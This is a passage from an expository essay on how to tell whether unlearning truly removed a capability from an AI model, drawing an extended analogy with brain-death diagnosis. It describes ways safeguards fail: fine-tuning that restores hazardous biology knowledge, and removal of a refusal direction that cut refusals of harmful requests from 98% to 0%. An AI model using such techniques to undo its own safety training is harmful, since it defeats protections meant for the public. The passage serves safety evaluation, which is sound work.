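The best possible cause for a model's ignorance would seem to be that it never saw the relevant text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

The stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could restore harmless ones. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

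A model could get 46% on the WMDP biology questions just by choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered one 35%. In a harder format, which scored each answer separately instead of showing the model all the options, they scored 36% and 24%, the latter no better than guessing. Filtering hardly changed the average score on four general benchmarks.

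Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, trains a model to redirect its activations when it reads harmful text. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, so a developer relying on those questions would have preferred it. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores at all. The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the defenses applied after training withstood.

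Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar reversal. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An RMU model was initially much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But the best filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model.

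That best model came from filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford point out that a document on one subject can contain useful fragments of another. For example, GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

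The difference between token filtering and document filtering matters for certification. Models needed 13 times as many tokens to recover after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The effect was also modest in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), where filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed about a third of the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities. Like "head injury", which can mean anything from a concussion to a destroyed brain, "filtered" can therefore mean anything from a slight reduction in a capability to its near absence.

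### Knowledge in deletable weights

Data filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove, and the model learns from it as usual. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is instead meant to control where in the model that knowledge is stored. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed it with researchers at Anthropic and tested it on a 254-million-parameter model they trained on English Wikipedia.

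The researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology. When the model read a biology article, all of its weights contributed to the prediction, but only the reserved weights changed. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

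They then fine-tuned this model, an RMU model and two filtered models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The weak filter had removed only biology articles, and the strict one had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. If the strictly filtered model serves as an approximate never-taught reference, the results give the relearning ratios defined earlier:

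| How the model lost biology | Steps to recover | Relearning ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| RMU after training | 50 | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 0.93 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 1.00 |
| SGTM | 350 | 1.00 |

General damage could have produced SGTM's good result, since its loss on other subjects was slightly higher than that of the filtered models. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning earlier copies of the filtered models that were as weak as SGTM on general text. Later in fine-tuning, the SGTM model recovered much like the earlier copy of the weakly filtered model. SGTM's advantage over filtering is therefore uncertain, but the gap between either approach and RMU is large.

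SGTM's main advantage is that it works even when some labels are missing. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model's Spanish ability was about what an ordinary model would gain from training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled total. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialize in Spanish, even unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed those weights. SGTM needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

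*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a separate small module to each layer for each restricted subject. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and four specialties: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a subject's modules had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the missing material. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt unlearning.

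GRAM also did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured how far through training an ordinary model was when it matched each method's model on the forgotten subjects. It was 60% of the way through for GRAM and 85% for filtering, where lower means better removal. GRAM stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

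With GRAM, a developer can also restore a capability to its ordinary level by turning a module's contribution back up from zero. This is useful for giving vetted users more access, but it means that switching the module off only suppresses the capability. The cause of the lost capability counts as removal only if the developer releases a copy without the module.

### A track record and a brain scan

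These experiments support a version of the known-cause rule. A developer who has only edited a model's outputs should not certify removal because the model passed a test, since the edited models quickly recovered the capability even when their answers had looked right. The rule need not shut out a future editing method that really works, because the method's inventors could first demonstrate it on small models, where it is practical to train a reference model that was never taught the capability.

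The analogy is weaker for the scan, the other half of the medical requirement. A scan shows the damage in this patient's brain, while a method's track record shows what happened to other models. The closest substitute is good training records, such as the list of excluded documents, proof that the student started from random weights, or a released file without the deleted modules. Those records can prove that the developer followed the procedure but not that it worked, because a model can infer some of what it never saw, whereas a patient has no comparable way to make up for a destroyed brainstem.

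The track record is also limited. It comes mostly from the methods' developers, who worked with models much smaller than the leading ones and used harmless subjects such as Korean or medicine as substitutes for dangerous capabilities. Roland and colleagues don't know how training a model to follow instructions would affect GRAM's separation of subjects. They also warn that some dangerous capabilities may overlap too much with useful ones to separate cleanly.

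In the GRAM experiments, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subject. But Roland and colleagues note in their blog post about the work that the larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones. So as models grow, the deletion can become a more convincing cause of lost capability even as the capability that remains becomes more dangerous.

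Filtering also differs from a brain injury because someone can supply the missing data later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, though they had never trained on the material, so filtering alone doesn't protect against a user who can find the text with a search engine. Adding circuit breaking kept the models from answering well even with the abstract, but no defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

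The practical obstacle to restoring the capability may be getting good data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and data for a real weapon would probably be harder to assemble. That makes the loss more durable, but in the sense of "permanent" rather than "irreversible", because it depends on what other people can obtain and choose to do.

In other respects a developer is better placed than a doctor. Doctors must infer the cause from scans and medical history, whereas a developer chooses the cause and can record every step. The developer can also apply the same procedure to many small models and count how often it works, which provides some evidence for the prior probability in Bayes' rule. To estimate the test's error rates, the developer needs models whose state is known, such as those with frozen lower layers.

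If doctors find no adequate cause for a patient's condition, they can only keep investigating. But if unlearning has only edited a model's outputs, the developer can distil the model into a new student model and test that instead.

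## How doctors rule out sedation, cold, metabolic disturbance and paralysis

Even when a severe brain injury has a known cause, doctors must rule out anything else that could be suppressing remaining brain function before they diagnose brain death. *Confounding factors in diagnosing brain death* (Burns and Login, 2002) describes a 62-year-old woman who collapsed at home and whose pulse returned only after about 35 minutes. Seven hours after admission, a scan showed severe damage throughout her brain from lack of oxygen. Three hours later she did not respond to pain, had no brainstem reflexes and made no attempt to breathe during a ten-minute apnea test. These are the three findings of brain death, and her injury could explain them.

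She also had hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid gland. Her blood level of thyroid-stimulating hormone was more than ten times the normal maximum, a sign that the gland was barely working. Severe hypothyroidism can lower body temperature and depress brain function. Burns and Login doubted that it had contributed much, since she had been awake and not obviously impaired before her heart stopped. They still could not diagnose brain death, because the thyroid problem might have made a terrible injury look worse. A further scan showed no blood flow to the brain, and at almost the same time distant relatives agreed to end treatment. Burns and Login stress that a hopeless prognosis can justify stopping treatment if the family agrees, but doesn't mean the patient is dead.

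The UK Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine's *Form for the Diagnosis of Death using Neurological Criteria* (2025) says that a factor "materially contributes" to coma or apnea if there could potentially be brainstem function once that factor was gone. Under this definition, a possibility is enough for concern. The doctors in the thyroid case thought that treating the hypothyroidism would probably change nothing, but they had not ruled out that it could make a difference.

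Doctors can exclude a confounder in four ways. They can correct it, for example by warming a cold patient. They can also measure it and show that it is too small to matter, or wait until it has gone. For some drugs, they can give a specific antagonist, a drug that blocks their effect, and watch for a response. Correction gives the clearest answer because doctors then examine the patient without the confounder, but it is not always possible.

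### Cold and low blood pressure

Cold slows the brain and can temporarily abolish reflexes. Wijdicks (2013) warns in *Pitfalls and slip-ups in brain death determination* that a core temperature below 32°C can leave the pupils fixed and stop the eyes from moving when the doctor turns the patient's head. Doctors can detect the problem with a thermometer and correct it by actively warming the patient.

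The US recommendations that Guideline Central reproduces require a core temperature of at least 36°C. If the patient's temperature has been 35.5°C or lower, doctors should also wait at least 24 hours after warming the patient back to 36°C. In the UK, the 24-hour wait applies after any temperature below 36°C, though brief dips after rewarming do not restart the wait.

These limits are much stricter than they used to be. The criteria that Burns and Login followed required only a temperature above 32°C, so their patient, who was at 33.1°C when a neurologist first examined her, already met the requirement. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges says it chose 36°C for consistency with other countries, and acknowledges that people can be awake and conscious below that temperature. The limit is therefore a safety margin, not the temperature at which reflexes disappear. Since it takes little to warm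 a patient by a degree or two, a generous margin seems reasonable.

Very low blood pressure can also abolish reflexes, because the brainstem needs a blood supply to work. Wijdicks notes that the reflexes may return after resuscitation. US doctors must keep an adult's systolic pressure, the peak with each heartbeat, at 100 mm Hg or more, and the mean pressure at 75 or more. They can raise the pressure with fluids and drugs. If a patient's normal pressure is unusual, they aim for that patient's baseline.

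Brain death often lowers a patient's temperature and blood pressure, so neither sign is evidence that the brain still works. Doctors correct whichever is low before testing.

### Blood chemistry

The brain and muscles also depend on the right concentrations of sugar and salts in the blood. Very low blood sugar can cause coma, and extreme potassium, phosphate or magnesium levels can leave the muscles too weak to respond. Blood tests detect all of these. The American Academy of Neurology's *2023 Brain Death Guideline* (2023), a supplement to the US recommendations, lists values that may confound the examination. The table compares the ranges that this list leaves acceptable with the UK figures and those in the Intensive Care Society of Ireland's *Diagnosis of Brain Death in adults* (2025). The US glucose and magnesium figures have been converted to the units the other two use.

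| Before testing an adult | United States | United Kingdom | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | at least 36°C | at least 36°C | above 36°C |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | at least 100 | normal for the patient | above 100, or mean above 60 |
| Mean blood pressure (mm Hg) | at least 75 | normal for the patient | above 60, or systolic above 100 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 130–160 | 125–160 | 125–155 |
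| Glucose (mmol/L) | 3.9–16.7 | 3.0–20.0 | 3.0–20.0 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 3–6 | above 2.0 | no figure |
| Magnesium (mmol/L) | 0.6–1.6 | 0.5–3.0 | 0.5–3.0 |
| Phosphate (mmol/L) | no figure | 0.5–3.0 | 0.5–3.0 |
| Blood pH | 7.3–7.5 | no figure | no figure |

The US list also covers calcium, ammonia, urea and thyroid hormone. The woman with hypothyroidism had a free thyroxine level (a measure of available thyroid hormone) of 0.4 ng/dL, exactly the US cut-off. UK doctors have no thyroid cut-off but must test hormone levels if they have any doubt.

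A sodium level of 127 would permit brain-death testing in London or Dublin but not in New York, while a level of 158 would permit it in London or New York but not in Dublin. Nobody has shown that the brain behaves differently at these values. The American Academy of Neurology says that the exact levels at which an abnormality affects the examination are uncertain, and that its thresholds are "based on consensus only".

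The limits still have a clinical basis. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges explains that low sodium rarely makes patients unresponsive while the level is above 115, so even the looser UK limit of 125 leaves some margin. Reports describe limp paralysis of all four limbs at potassium levels below 1.0, half the UK limit. The margin is smaller for high sodium, since levels above 160 can accompany unresponsiveness. A fixed limit also prevents doctors from deciding under pressure that a patient's abnormality probably doesn't matter. But a value just inside the range is weak evidence that the patient's chemistry is harmless, and the UK form has a separate question about whether any other disturbance could be contributing.

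Correcting a metabolic disturbance can create another confounder. If doctors raise a very low sodium level too quickly, they can damage the insulation around nerve fibers and cause a different coma, which may also be reversible. If they cannot correct the chemistry, the US recommendations require an ancillary test in addition to the examination and apnea test.

### Sedatives and the half-life calculation

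Sedatives are harder to exclude because doctors often give them to the same patients they later test. A large enough dose can remove consciousness, breathing and reflexes together. Doctors first check the patient's history and medication chart, then run toxicology screens and measure drug levels. Pupils narrower than 2 mm are inconsistent with brain death and may point to poisoning.

A drug screen can miss the drug responsible for a coma. *Coma With Absent Brainstem Reflexes and a Burst Suppression on EEG* (Farhat, El Halabi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 68-year-old man in a deep coma whose pupils did not react and who had no corneal or gag reflex. His urine screen was positive for benzodiazepines and opiates, which are both sedating, but the main cause was baclofen, a muscle relaxant that routine urine screens do not detect. His doctors suspected baclofen because he had a prescription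 for it, and a blood test later found it at about seven times the upper limit of the reference range. He was following commands on the third day and went home on the ninth with no neurological problems.

If doctors cannot measure a drug, they calculate how long it needs to leave the body. The half-life is the time in which the amount falls by half. If it stays constant at $h$ hours, the fraction left $t$ hours after the last dose is

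$$f=\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}.$$

The US recommendations ask for at least five half-lives, which leave $(1/2)^5=1/32$, or about 3%. For midazolam, a common sedative with a half-life of about three hours in adults, that takes 15 hours. But the American Academy of Neurology's supplement lists several conditions that make drugs last longer:

| Drug | Usual adult half-life | Five half-lives | Slower case | Five half-lives then |
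|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Midazolam | 3 hours | 15 hours | liver impairment, 2.5 times as long | 37.5 hours |
| Fentanyl | 2–4 hours | 10–20 hours | old age, 5 times as long | 50–100 hours |
| Lorazepam | 14 hours | 70 hours | end-stage kidney disease, 18 hours | 90 hours |
| Propofol | 4–7 hours | 20–35 hours | infusion for over 10 days, 1–3 days | 5–15 days |

A doctor who overlooked the liver problem and tested after 15 hours would have allowed only two half-lives of midazolam. A quarter of the drug would remain in the body, eight times as much as intended. Propofol poses a different problem because it builds up in body tissues during a long infusion, and they release it slowly into the blood after the infusion stops.

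Earlier cooling has a similar effect because the liver clears many drugs more slowly when it is cold. *Hypothermia in bleeding trauma* reports that clearance of drugs broken down by one major enzyme family falls by roughly 7–22% for each degree below 37°C. If that loss compounds, clearance at 33°C is 37–75% of normal. The half-life lengthens in proportion, so midazolam's five half-lives would take about 20 to 41 hours instead of 15 in a patient who stayed that cold. *Physiological Changes in Subjects Exposed to Accidental Hypothermia* describes a study in which researchers gave a steady midazolam infusion to eight cooled patients and seven at normal temperature. The drug reached a stable level only in the patients at normal temperature, as one would expect if cold patients eliminate it more slowly.

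Rewarming does not immediately solve this. Wijdicks explains that the liver may take time to recover, and that blood returning to previously cold tissue can carry stored sedatives back into circulation. The Intensive Care Society of Ireland notes that movement can take up to five days to return after cooling to 32–34°C, and suggests delaying testing for that long, especially after large doses of sedatives. The 24 hours in the US and UK rules look like a bare minimum by comparison, though both require doctors to exclude drug effects separately.

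Five half-lives also leave 3% of the starting amount, so a patient who began with 32 times the usual level would still have a full usual level. An overdose may also lengthen the half-life. Farhat and colleagues report that baclofen's half-life, normally three or four hours, can exceed 30 hours after a toxic dose. At 30 hours, five half-lives take more than six days. A drug can also break down into an active product that clears slowly. The active product of diazepam, another sedative, has a half-life of about 87 hours, so five half-lives take 18 days.

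Measuring the blood level avoids some of this guesswork, but the doctor still has to decide what level is safe. US doctors may go ahead if the level is within or below the therapeutic range and they judge that the drug isn't contributing to the patient's unresponsiveness, but the Irish guideline calls for a level below that range. The UK view is that an injured brain may be more sensitive to sedatives than a healthy one, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter rule. The US sets specific limits for pentobarbital, a long-lasting barbiturate (5 micrograms per milliliter), and for alcohol (80 mg per deciliter).

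The blood level is also only an indirect measure of the drug in the brain, which clears baclofen more slowly. Farhat and colleagues reviewed nine patients, including their own, who had deep baclofen comas and a severely abnormal pattern of brain activity. All nine recovered, including a 14-year-old who had no brainstem reflexes at a blood level of only 0.6 micrograms per milliliter, the top of the reference range.

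### Antagonists

To check for sedation, doctors can give naloxone, which blocks opioids such as morphine and fentanyl, or flumazenil, which blocks benzodiazepines such as midazolam. The Intensive Care Society of Ireland holds that brain death is excluded if the patient's examination changes after either drug. If nothing changes, a sedative may still be acting. The dose of naloxone or flumazenil may have been too small, or the sedative may be of another kind, such as baclofen, which has no antidote.

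Experts disagree about how useful it is to give a drug's antagonist. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges allows doctors to use antagonists to confirm that a drug is causing the coma. The American Academy of Neurology permits them for some drugs after doctors weigh the risks and benefits. Wijdicks discourages naloxone and flumazenil because their effect is brief and predicts little. This is a convincing reason not to rely on a lack of response, but it is less convincing when a patient starts to move, since that result would prevent a false declaration of death.

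### Paralysis and the nerve stimulator

A paralyzing drug can stop the muscles from working while the brain works normally. The patient then cannot cough, blink or breathe, whatever the state of the brainstem. Doctors use these drugs in intensive care, and most wear off faster than sedatives, but organ failure can prolong their effects too. The half-life of rocuronium is 1.4–2.4 hours in adults and about 4.3 hours in those with liver impairment.

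To check for paralysis, doctors use a train-of-four stimulator, which sends four small electrical pulses to a nerve. The muscle that the nerve controls can twitch in response even if the brain isn't working. If it twitches, paralysis of that muscle doesn't explain why it failed to respond during the doctor's examination. If there is no twitch, the failure to respond is not evidence about the brain. A knee jerk or other tendon reflex can also rule out paralysis, since it runs through the spinal cord.

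Doctors need to check for paralysis even when nobody has given a paralyzing drug, because Guillain-Barré syndrome can, in very rare cases, look like brain death. In this disease the immune system attacks the nerves, usually causing weakness that spreads upward from the legs.

*A Case of Acute Motor Axonal Neuropathy Mimicking Brain Death* (Ravikumar, Poysophon and colleagues, 2016) describes a 60-year-old man who was neurologically normal when he entered the hospital. By the fifth day he was completely limp, had no brainstem reflexes and no longer triggered breaths on the ventilator. Staff told his family he would most likely not survive. After a transfer, new doctors doubted the apparent diagnosis because neither his history nor his scans showed a catastrophic brain injury. Recordings showed normal electrical activity in his brain, but electrically stimulating the nerves that control his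 arms and legs produced no muscle response. He began to breathe on day 11 and followed commands on day 27. Six months later he could sit in a chair and mouth words.

Doctors did not perform an apnea test on him. Ravikumar and colleagues think he would probably have met its threshold, because his breathing muscles could not have responded however much carbon dioxide built up. An apnea test is valuable because it gives the brain a strong stimulus to breathe, but it cannot show whether the brain responded if the nerves cannot carry signals to the breathing muscles.

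Two later reports describe similar cases, but doctors did not measure how well the nerves carried signals (a nerve conduction study) in either one. *Guillain Barré Syndrome Mimicking Brain Death* (James, Mohan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test was not technically feasible for a 66-year-old patient, whose reflexes returned after about a week. *Lessons from a Severe Case of Fulminant Guillain–Barré Syndrome* (Saunders, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man who could open his eyes on command when he arrived but lost all his brainstem reflexes within 48 hours, although he was not on any paralyzing drugs. His pupils reacted again by day 9, and about a year later he was walking independently.

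That man's scans showed a small stroke in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, but it was not severe enough to explain the findings, so the known-cause rule protects such a patient. The stimulator is a second safeguard, but a twitch in one limb does not prove that the nerves to the face or the breathing muscles work. If doctors suspect a wider nerve disease, they need to investigate further.

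### Observation periods

After a cardiac arrest, brain cells that have gone without oxygen may stop working and recover later. Doctors can't correct this or reverse it with an antagonist, and no blood test shows which cells will recover, so they have to wait. The US recommendations set a minimum wait of 24 hours after this kind of injury for patients aged two or over, and 48 hours after any acute brain injury for younger children. For other injuries in patients aged two or over, they set no general minimum and advise basing the wait on how the particular injury develops.

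The UK and Ireland also set a six-hour minimum for other causes and a 24-hour minimum after oxygen loss, but they count the 24 hours from different moments. Ireland counts from the return of circulation, and the UK counts from the last observed brainstem reflex or breath. If a patient's circulation returned at noon on Monday and the last reflex disappeared at midnight that night, Irish doctors could begin testing at noon on Tuesday, while UK doctors would have to wait until the end of Tuesday. Under any of these rules, the woman with hypothyroidism would have been ineligible for testing ten hours after admission, even with a healthy thyroid.

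The waits overlap, so testing can start only when the last one ends. In an invented case, doctors cool a patient to 33°C after a cardiac arrest, then finish rewarming to 36°C and stop midazolam at hour 32. The 24-hour wait after oxygen loss is already over by then. The US wait after rewarming ends at hour 56. If the patient's liver is impaired, five half-lives of midazolam end at about hour 70, and lingering effects of the cooling could push that later. A reliable midazolam blood level might allow doctors to test at hour 56 instead. Irish doctors who followed the five-day suggestion would wait until hour 152.

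Wijdicks argues against requiring a gap between two examinations in adults, because the actual delay can grow to three times the required one, and the heart may stop before surgeons can recover organs for transplant. For children, however, US doctors must leave at least 12 hours between the two examinations.

No fixed waiting period rules out every confounder. The man in Ravikumar and colleagues' report showed no brainstem function for seven days, so neither a 24-hour wait nor a second examination the next day would have revealed the mistake. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges therefore treats its waiting times as minimums. If doctors remain unsure whether the patient could recover, they must wait longer, and if the doubt persists, they cannot diagnose death by these criteria.

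## What can make a model seem to have lost a capability

An unlearned model can give wrong answers for reasons other than removal of the capability. Evaluators have no standard list of these confounders, but experiments have found at least six. The table lists them in a sensible order for checking. For example, evaluators need software that reads the answers correctly before they can reliably look for a hidden refusal.

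| Confounder | How it hides the capability | Check | Result that clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty evaluation code | The software garbles the question or misreads the answer | Run the same code on the model from before unlearning | That model gets nearly everything right, and a deliberately wrong answer key scores low |
| General damage | The model can hardly answer anything | Ask retained questions of the same form and difficulty | Accuracy stays close to its level before unlearning |
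| Answer-format failure | The model gives its answer in a form that the scorer rejects | Read the answers and compare the probabilities of the options | The answers are well formed but wrong |
| Learned refusal | The model declines to answer | Use questions that leave no room for refusal | The model does no better than a never-taught reference |
| Forgetting tied to wording | Only the phrasings used in unlearning fail | Ask for the same facts in new wordings and formats | The model does no better than the reference in any of them |
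| Numerical precision and pruning | Small changes to the weights block the answer, and compression undoes them | Test compressed copies | They do no better than an equally compressed reference |

A model that passes all six checks may still have the capability in suppressed form. The checks only make its wrong answers worth interpreting, much as warming a cold patient does for a missing reflex.

### Faults in the evaluation code

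Kaleem found two such faults in an early, unpublished version of the November 2026 study of invented people and their birth cities. One of the models, GPT-2 Small, receives a position number with every token. To run several questions at once, the software made them the same length by putting filler tokens in front of the shorter ones. It counted the filler when numbering positions, so the real words in the shorter questions had the wrong numbers.

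For one question, the model gave the right city a probability of about 2% in a padded batch, but 99.9% when Kaleem ran the question alone. The model had learned every fact and had not gone through unlearning. The faulty code still put its accuracy at 0.38 on the forget set and 0.33 on the retain set, and correcting the fault raised both to 1.0. Kaleem then had to choose the study's models again, because the original choice relied on the wrong scores.

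In an unlearned model, a score of 0.38 could have been mistaken for partial forgetting, and 0.33 for general damage. The check uses the model from before unlearning because the fault is obvious only in a model that should get everything right.

The other fault affected the activation measurements and, like the first, produced no error message. Kaleem's code put a start marker before each text, although that marker had not appeared in the models' training or in the quiz. The activations therefore came from a different input than the answers did.

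In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) deliberately introduced faults when training a model that handles images and text to memorize 100 science questions. With correct code, the model's accuracy rose by 31 percentage points more on those questions than on others. With a fault that made the model train on the whole text instead of just the answers, the difference was −4 points, and with too little training it was 2. Both faulty runs finished normally. A developer who then tried to unlearn the questions would have reported removing something the model had never learned. Two other suspected faults made no difference.

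Scoring rules can also fail. One lenient rule counted an answer as right if the correct letter appeared anywhere in it. When the prompt left out the answer options, an untrained model scored 87% against the correct letters and 84% against deliberately wrong ones, so the rule barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues also found that a popular benchmark with 4,377 entries had only 1,175 different questions. A random split would put copies of about half the forget set into the retain set, so the developer would train the model to keep what it was supposed to lose.

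A fault in the scoring code can make a model seem to have lost a capability. Running the same code again repeats the fault, so a useful second check would need a separately written scorer. This is partly like the US rule that two different clinicians must examine a child for brain death, since one may notice the other's mistake.

### General damage and the nerve stimulator

A model can fail questions about the forget set because unlearning has damaged its abilities in general. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied gradient ascent without a retain term to a model that had learned a set of news articles. The model then scored 0 out of 100 both on questions about the articles it should forget and on questions about those it should keep. A model retrained without the unwanted articles scored 33 on the first set of questions and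 55 on the second.

Doctors use a nerve stimulator to check that a patient's muscles can respond at all. The equivalent for a model is a set of retained questions with the same form and difficulty as the forgotten ones. Answering them requires the model to read the same kind of prompt and produce the same kind of answer, but not to have the forgotten knowledge. In the Tamsin Orrell example, the model still gave the right birth city for all 52 people in the retain set. General damage, a format problem, or a code fault that affects all such questions therefore can't explain why it named the wrong city for her.

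The comparison can be put in numbers. If $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the accuracies on the forget set before and after unlearning, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ are those on the matched retained questions, then

$$\text{specific loss}=(F_0-F_1)-(R_0-R_1).$$

Suppose accuracy on the forget set falls from 90% to 30%. If accuracy on the retained questions falls from 90% to 85%, the loss specific to the forget set is 55 points. If it falls from 90% to 40%, the specific loss is only 10 points, and most of the apparent forgetting is general damage to the model. This measure is rough because accuracy can't fall much below chance.

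The form of the questions matters because a model that can still pick a letter on a multiple-choice test may have lost the ability to write a sentence. Their difficulty also matters, since even a badly damaged model may correctly answer easy questions about retained material, which would make the damage look like specific forgetting.

A good score on a general knowledge test doesn't show that a model is undamaged in a particular subject, just as a twitch in one limb doesn't show that the breathing muscles work. Scores on such a test barely changed when RMU harmed a model's knowledge of introductory virology. Questions from a neighboring subject are more informative, but a low score on them could mean either that the model is damaged or that the unlearning removed more than the developer intended.

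Damage to a model can also reverse the meaning of a low score on the forget set. Khan and colleagues compared 234 unlearned models with reference models trained only on the retain set. The references still got 77–85% of the forget set right, because they could infer many of the answers from other material. Among the 64 unlearned models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen below 70%, those that seemed to have forgotten most were the furthest from the references' scores. Among the other 170, lower accuracy on the forget set usually meant a closer match.

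Low blood pressure and metabolic disturbance are only loose medical counterparts, although they too can depress many functions at once. Doctors testing for brain death are looking for widespread loss, and they exclude these conditions because the loss might be temporary. A developer claims that the model has lost one capability and kept the rest, so widespread loss contradicts the claim even if it is permanent.

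### Answers in the wrong format

Paralysis is a much better match for answer-format failure. In both cases the earlier steps may work normally, but the patient or model can't respond in the form the examiner is looking for.

*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) describes models that learned to solve mathematics problems with numerical answers while unlearning a set of multiple-choice questions. The models often stopped answering in the multiple-choice format, even on subjects that were not being unlearned. The scorer counted every badly formatted answer as wrong, so the models appeared to have forgotten those subjects too.

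Format problems can also hide forgetting. After strong unlearning with NPO, one of Khan and colleagues' models answered some questions with several letters. The lenient scoring rule gave it 90% on the forget set because the right letter was often among them. It scored 67% when only the letter to which it assigned the highest probability counted as its answer.

Comparing probabilities in this way avoids most format problems, but it can make an incoherent model look capable, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers. If the model answers the retained questions in the right format and gives well-formed but wrong answers to the forgotten ones, a format problem does not explain the wrong answers.

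### Learned refusal

A model may be able to answer a question but decline because it was trained to decline. Some unlearning methods train models to give replies that look like refusals. The method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), for example, trains the model to say "No idea" about the topics it is meant to forget, and a model that had lost the knowledge could sensibly give the same reply.

Refusals may also spread to questions the model should still answer. In one test, 4.2% of replies to questions about neighboring topics were refusals or strings of repeated refusal words. The rate was 0.5% for space missions and 9% for topics close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. A developer who tests only distant subjects could miss these refusals.

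A high refusal rate on open questions is very weak evidence of ignorance. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put the WMDP questions to two models that had not gone through unlearning. The models almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, which leaves little room for refusal. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on questions they never refused.

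The same approach exposes refusal in an unlearned model. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that makes a model refuse by adjusting its activations while it runs. The method did well on open questions, but when they disallowed refusal, the model picked the right option 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

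Their own method trains the model to refuse and separately lowers the probability of the forgotten answer. The right option's average rank among the four, where 1 is the option the model rates most likely, went from 1.47 before unlearning to 2.63 afterwards, close to the 2.5 that random ranking would give. The researchers also checked that the right option did not usually come last. A model that always ranked it last would score zero, but anyone could recover the answer by choosing the least likely option.

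This is close to what a clearing result should look like, but random ranking is the right target only if a reference model that was never taught the material would have to guess. The reference models in Khan and colleagues' experiments could infer most of the answers, so random ranking would be too low a target for questions like those.

A small 2026 experiment tested refusal more directly by removing the mechanism behind it. Earlier research found that refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. The researcher looked for this direction in six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with a different method to unlearn hazardous biology. Only one version, which used a variant of RMU, allowed a clean result. Removing the direction cut that model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. Its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions did not rise, and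 the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

As controls, the researcher removed a matched direction, constructed in the same way, and several random directions. Removing these did not raise accuracy either. If removing the refusal direction had raised accuracy, the controls would have shown whether removing any direction did the same. Since it did not, the fall in refusals is more important evidence than the controls, because it shows that the intervention worked.

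Refusal was therefore not hiding the answers in this model, but the knowledge was still there. Removing a different direction, based on how unlearning had changed the activations, raised the model's accuracy from 34% to 58%, compared with 73% for the original model. Some of that gain may be superficial, because fewer than half of the newly correct answers in a sample the researcher read came with reasoning that supported them.

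The other five models show that one confounder can make it hard to test for another. In the standard RMU model, removing the direction only partly stopped the refusals. Another model rarely refused harmful requests in the first place, so there was almost no refusal to remove. The remaining three were too incoherent for a meaningful test. One of them, unlearned with gradient difference, scored 26% on hazardous biology but only 25% on general knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

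Refusal is only loosely comparable to sedation, because a sedative acts on much of the brain and leaves the body, while a learned refusal is selective and stays in the weights. Removing a refusal mechanism is more like giving an antagonist such as naloxone. If a patient doesn't respond to naloxone, other sedatives could still be responsible. Similarly, if a capability doesn't return after a refusal mechanism is removed, that rules out only that mechanism.

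### Forgetting tied to particular wordings

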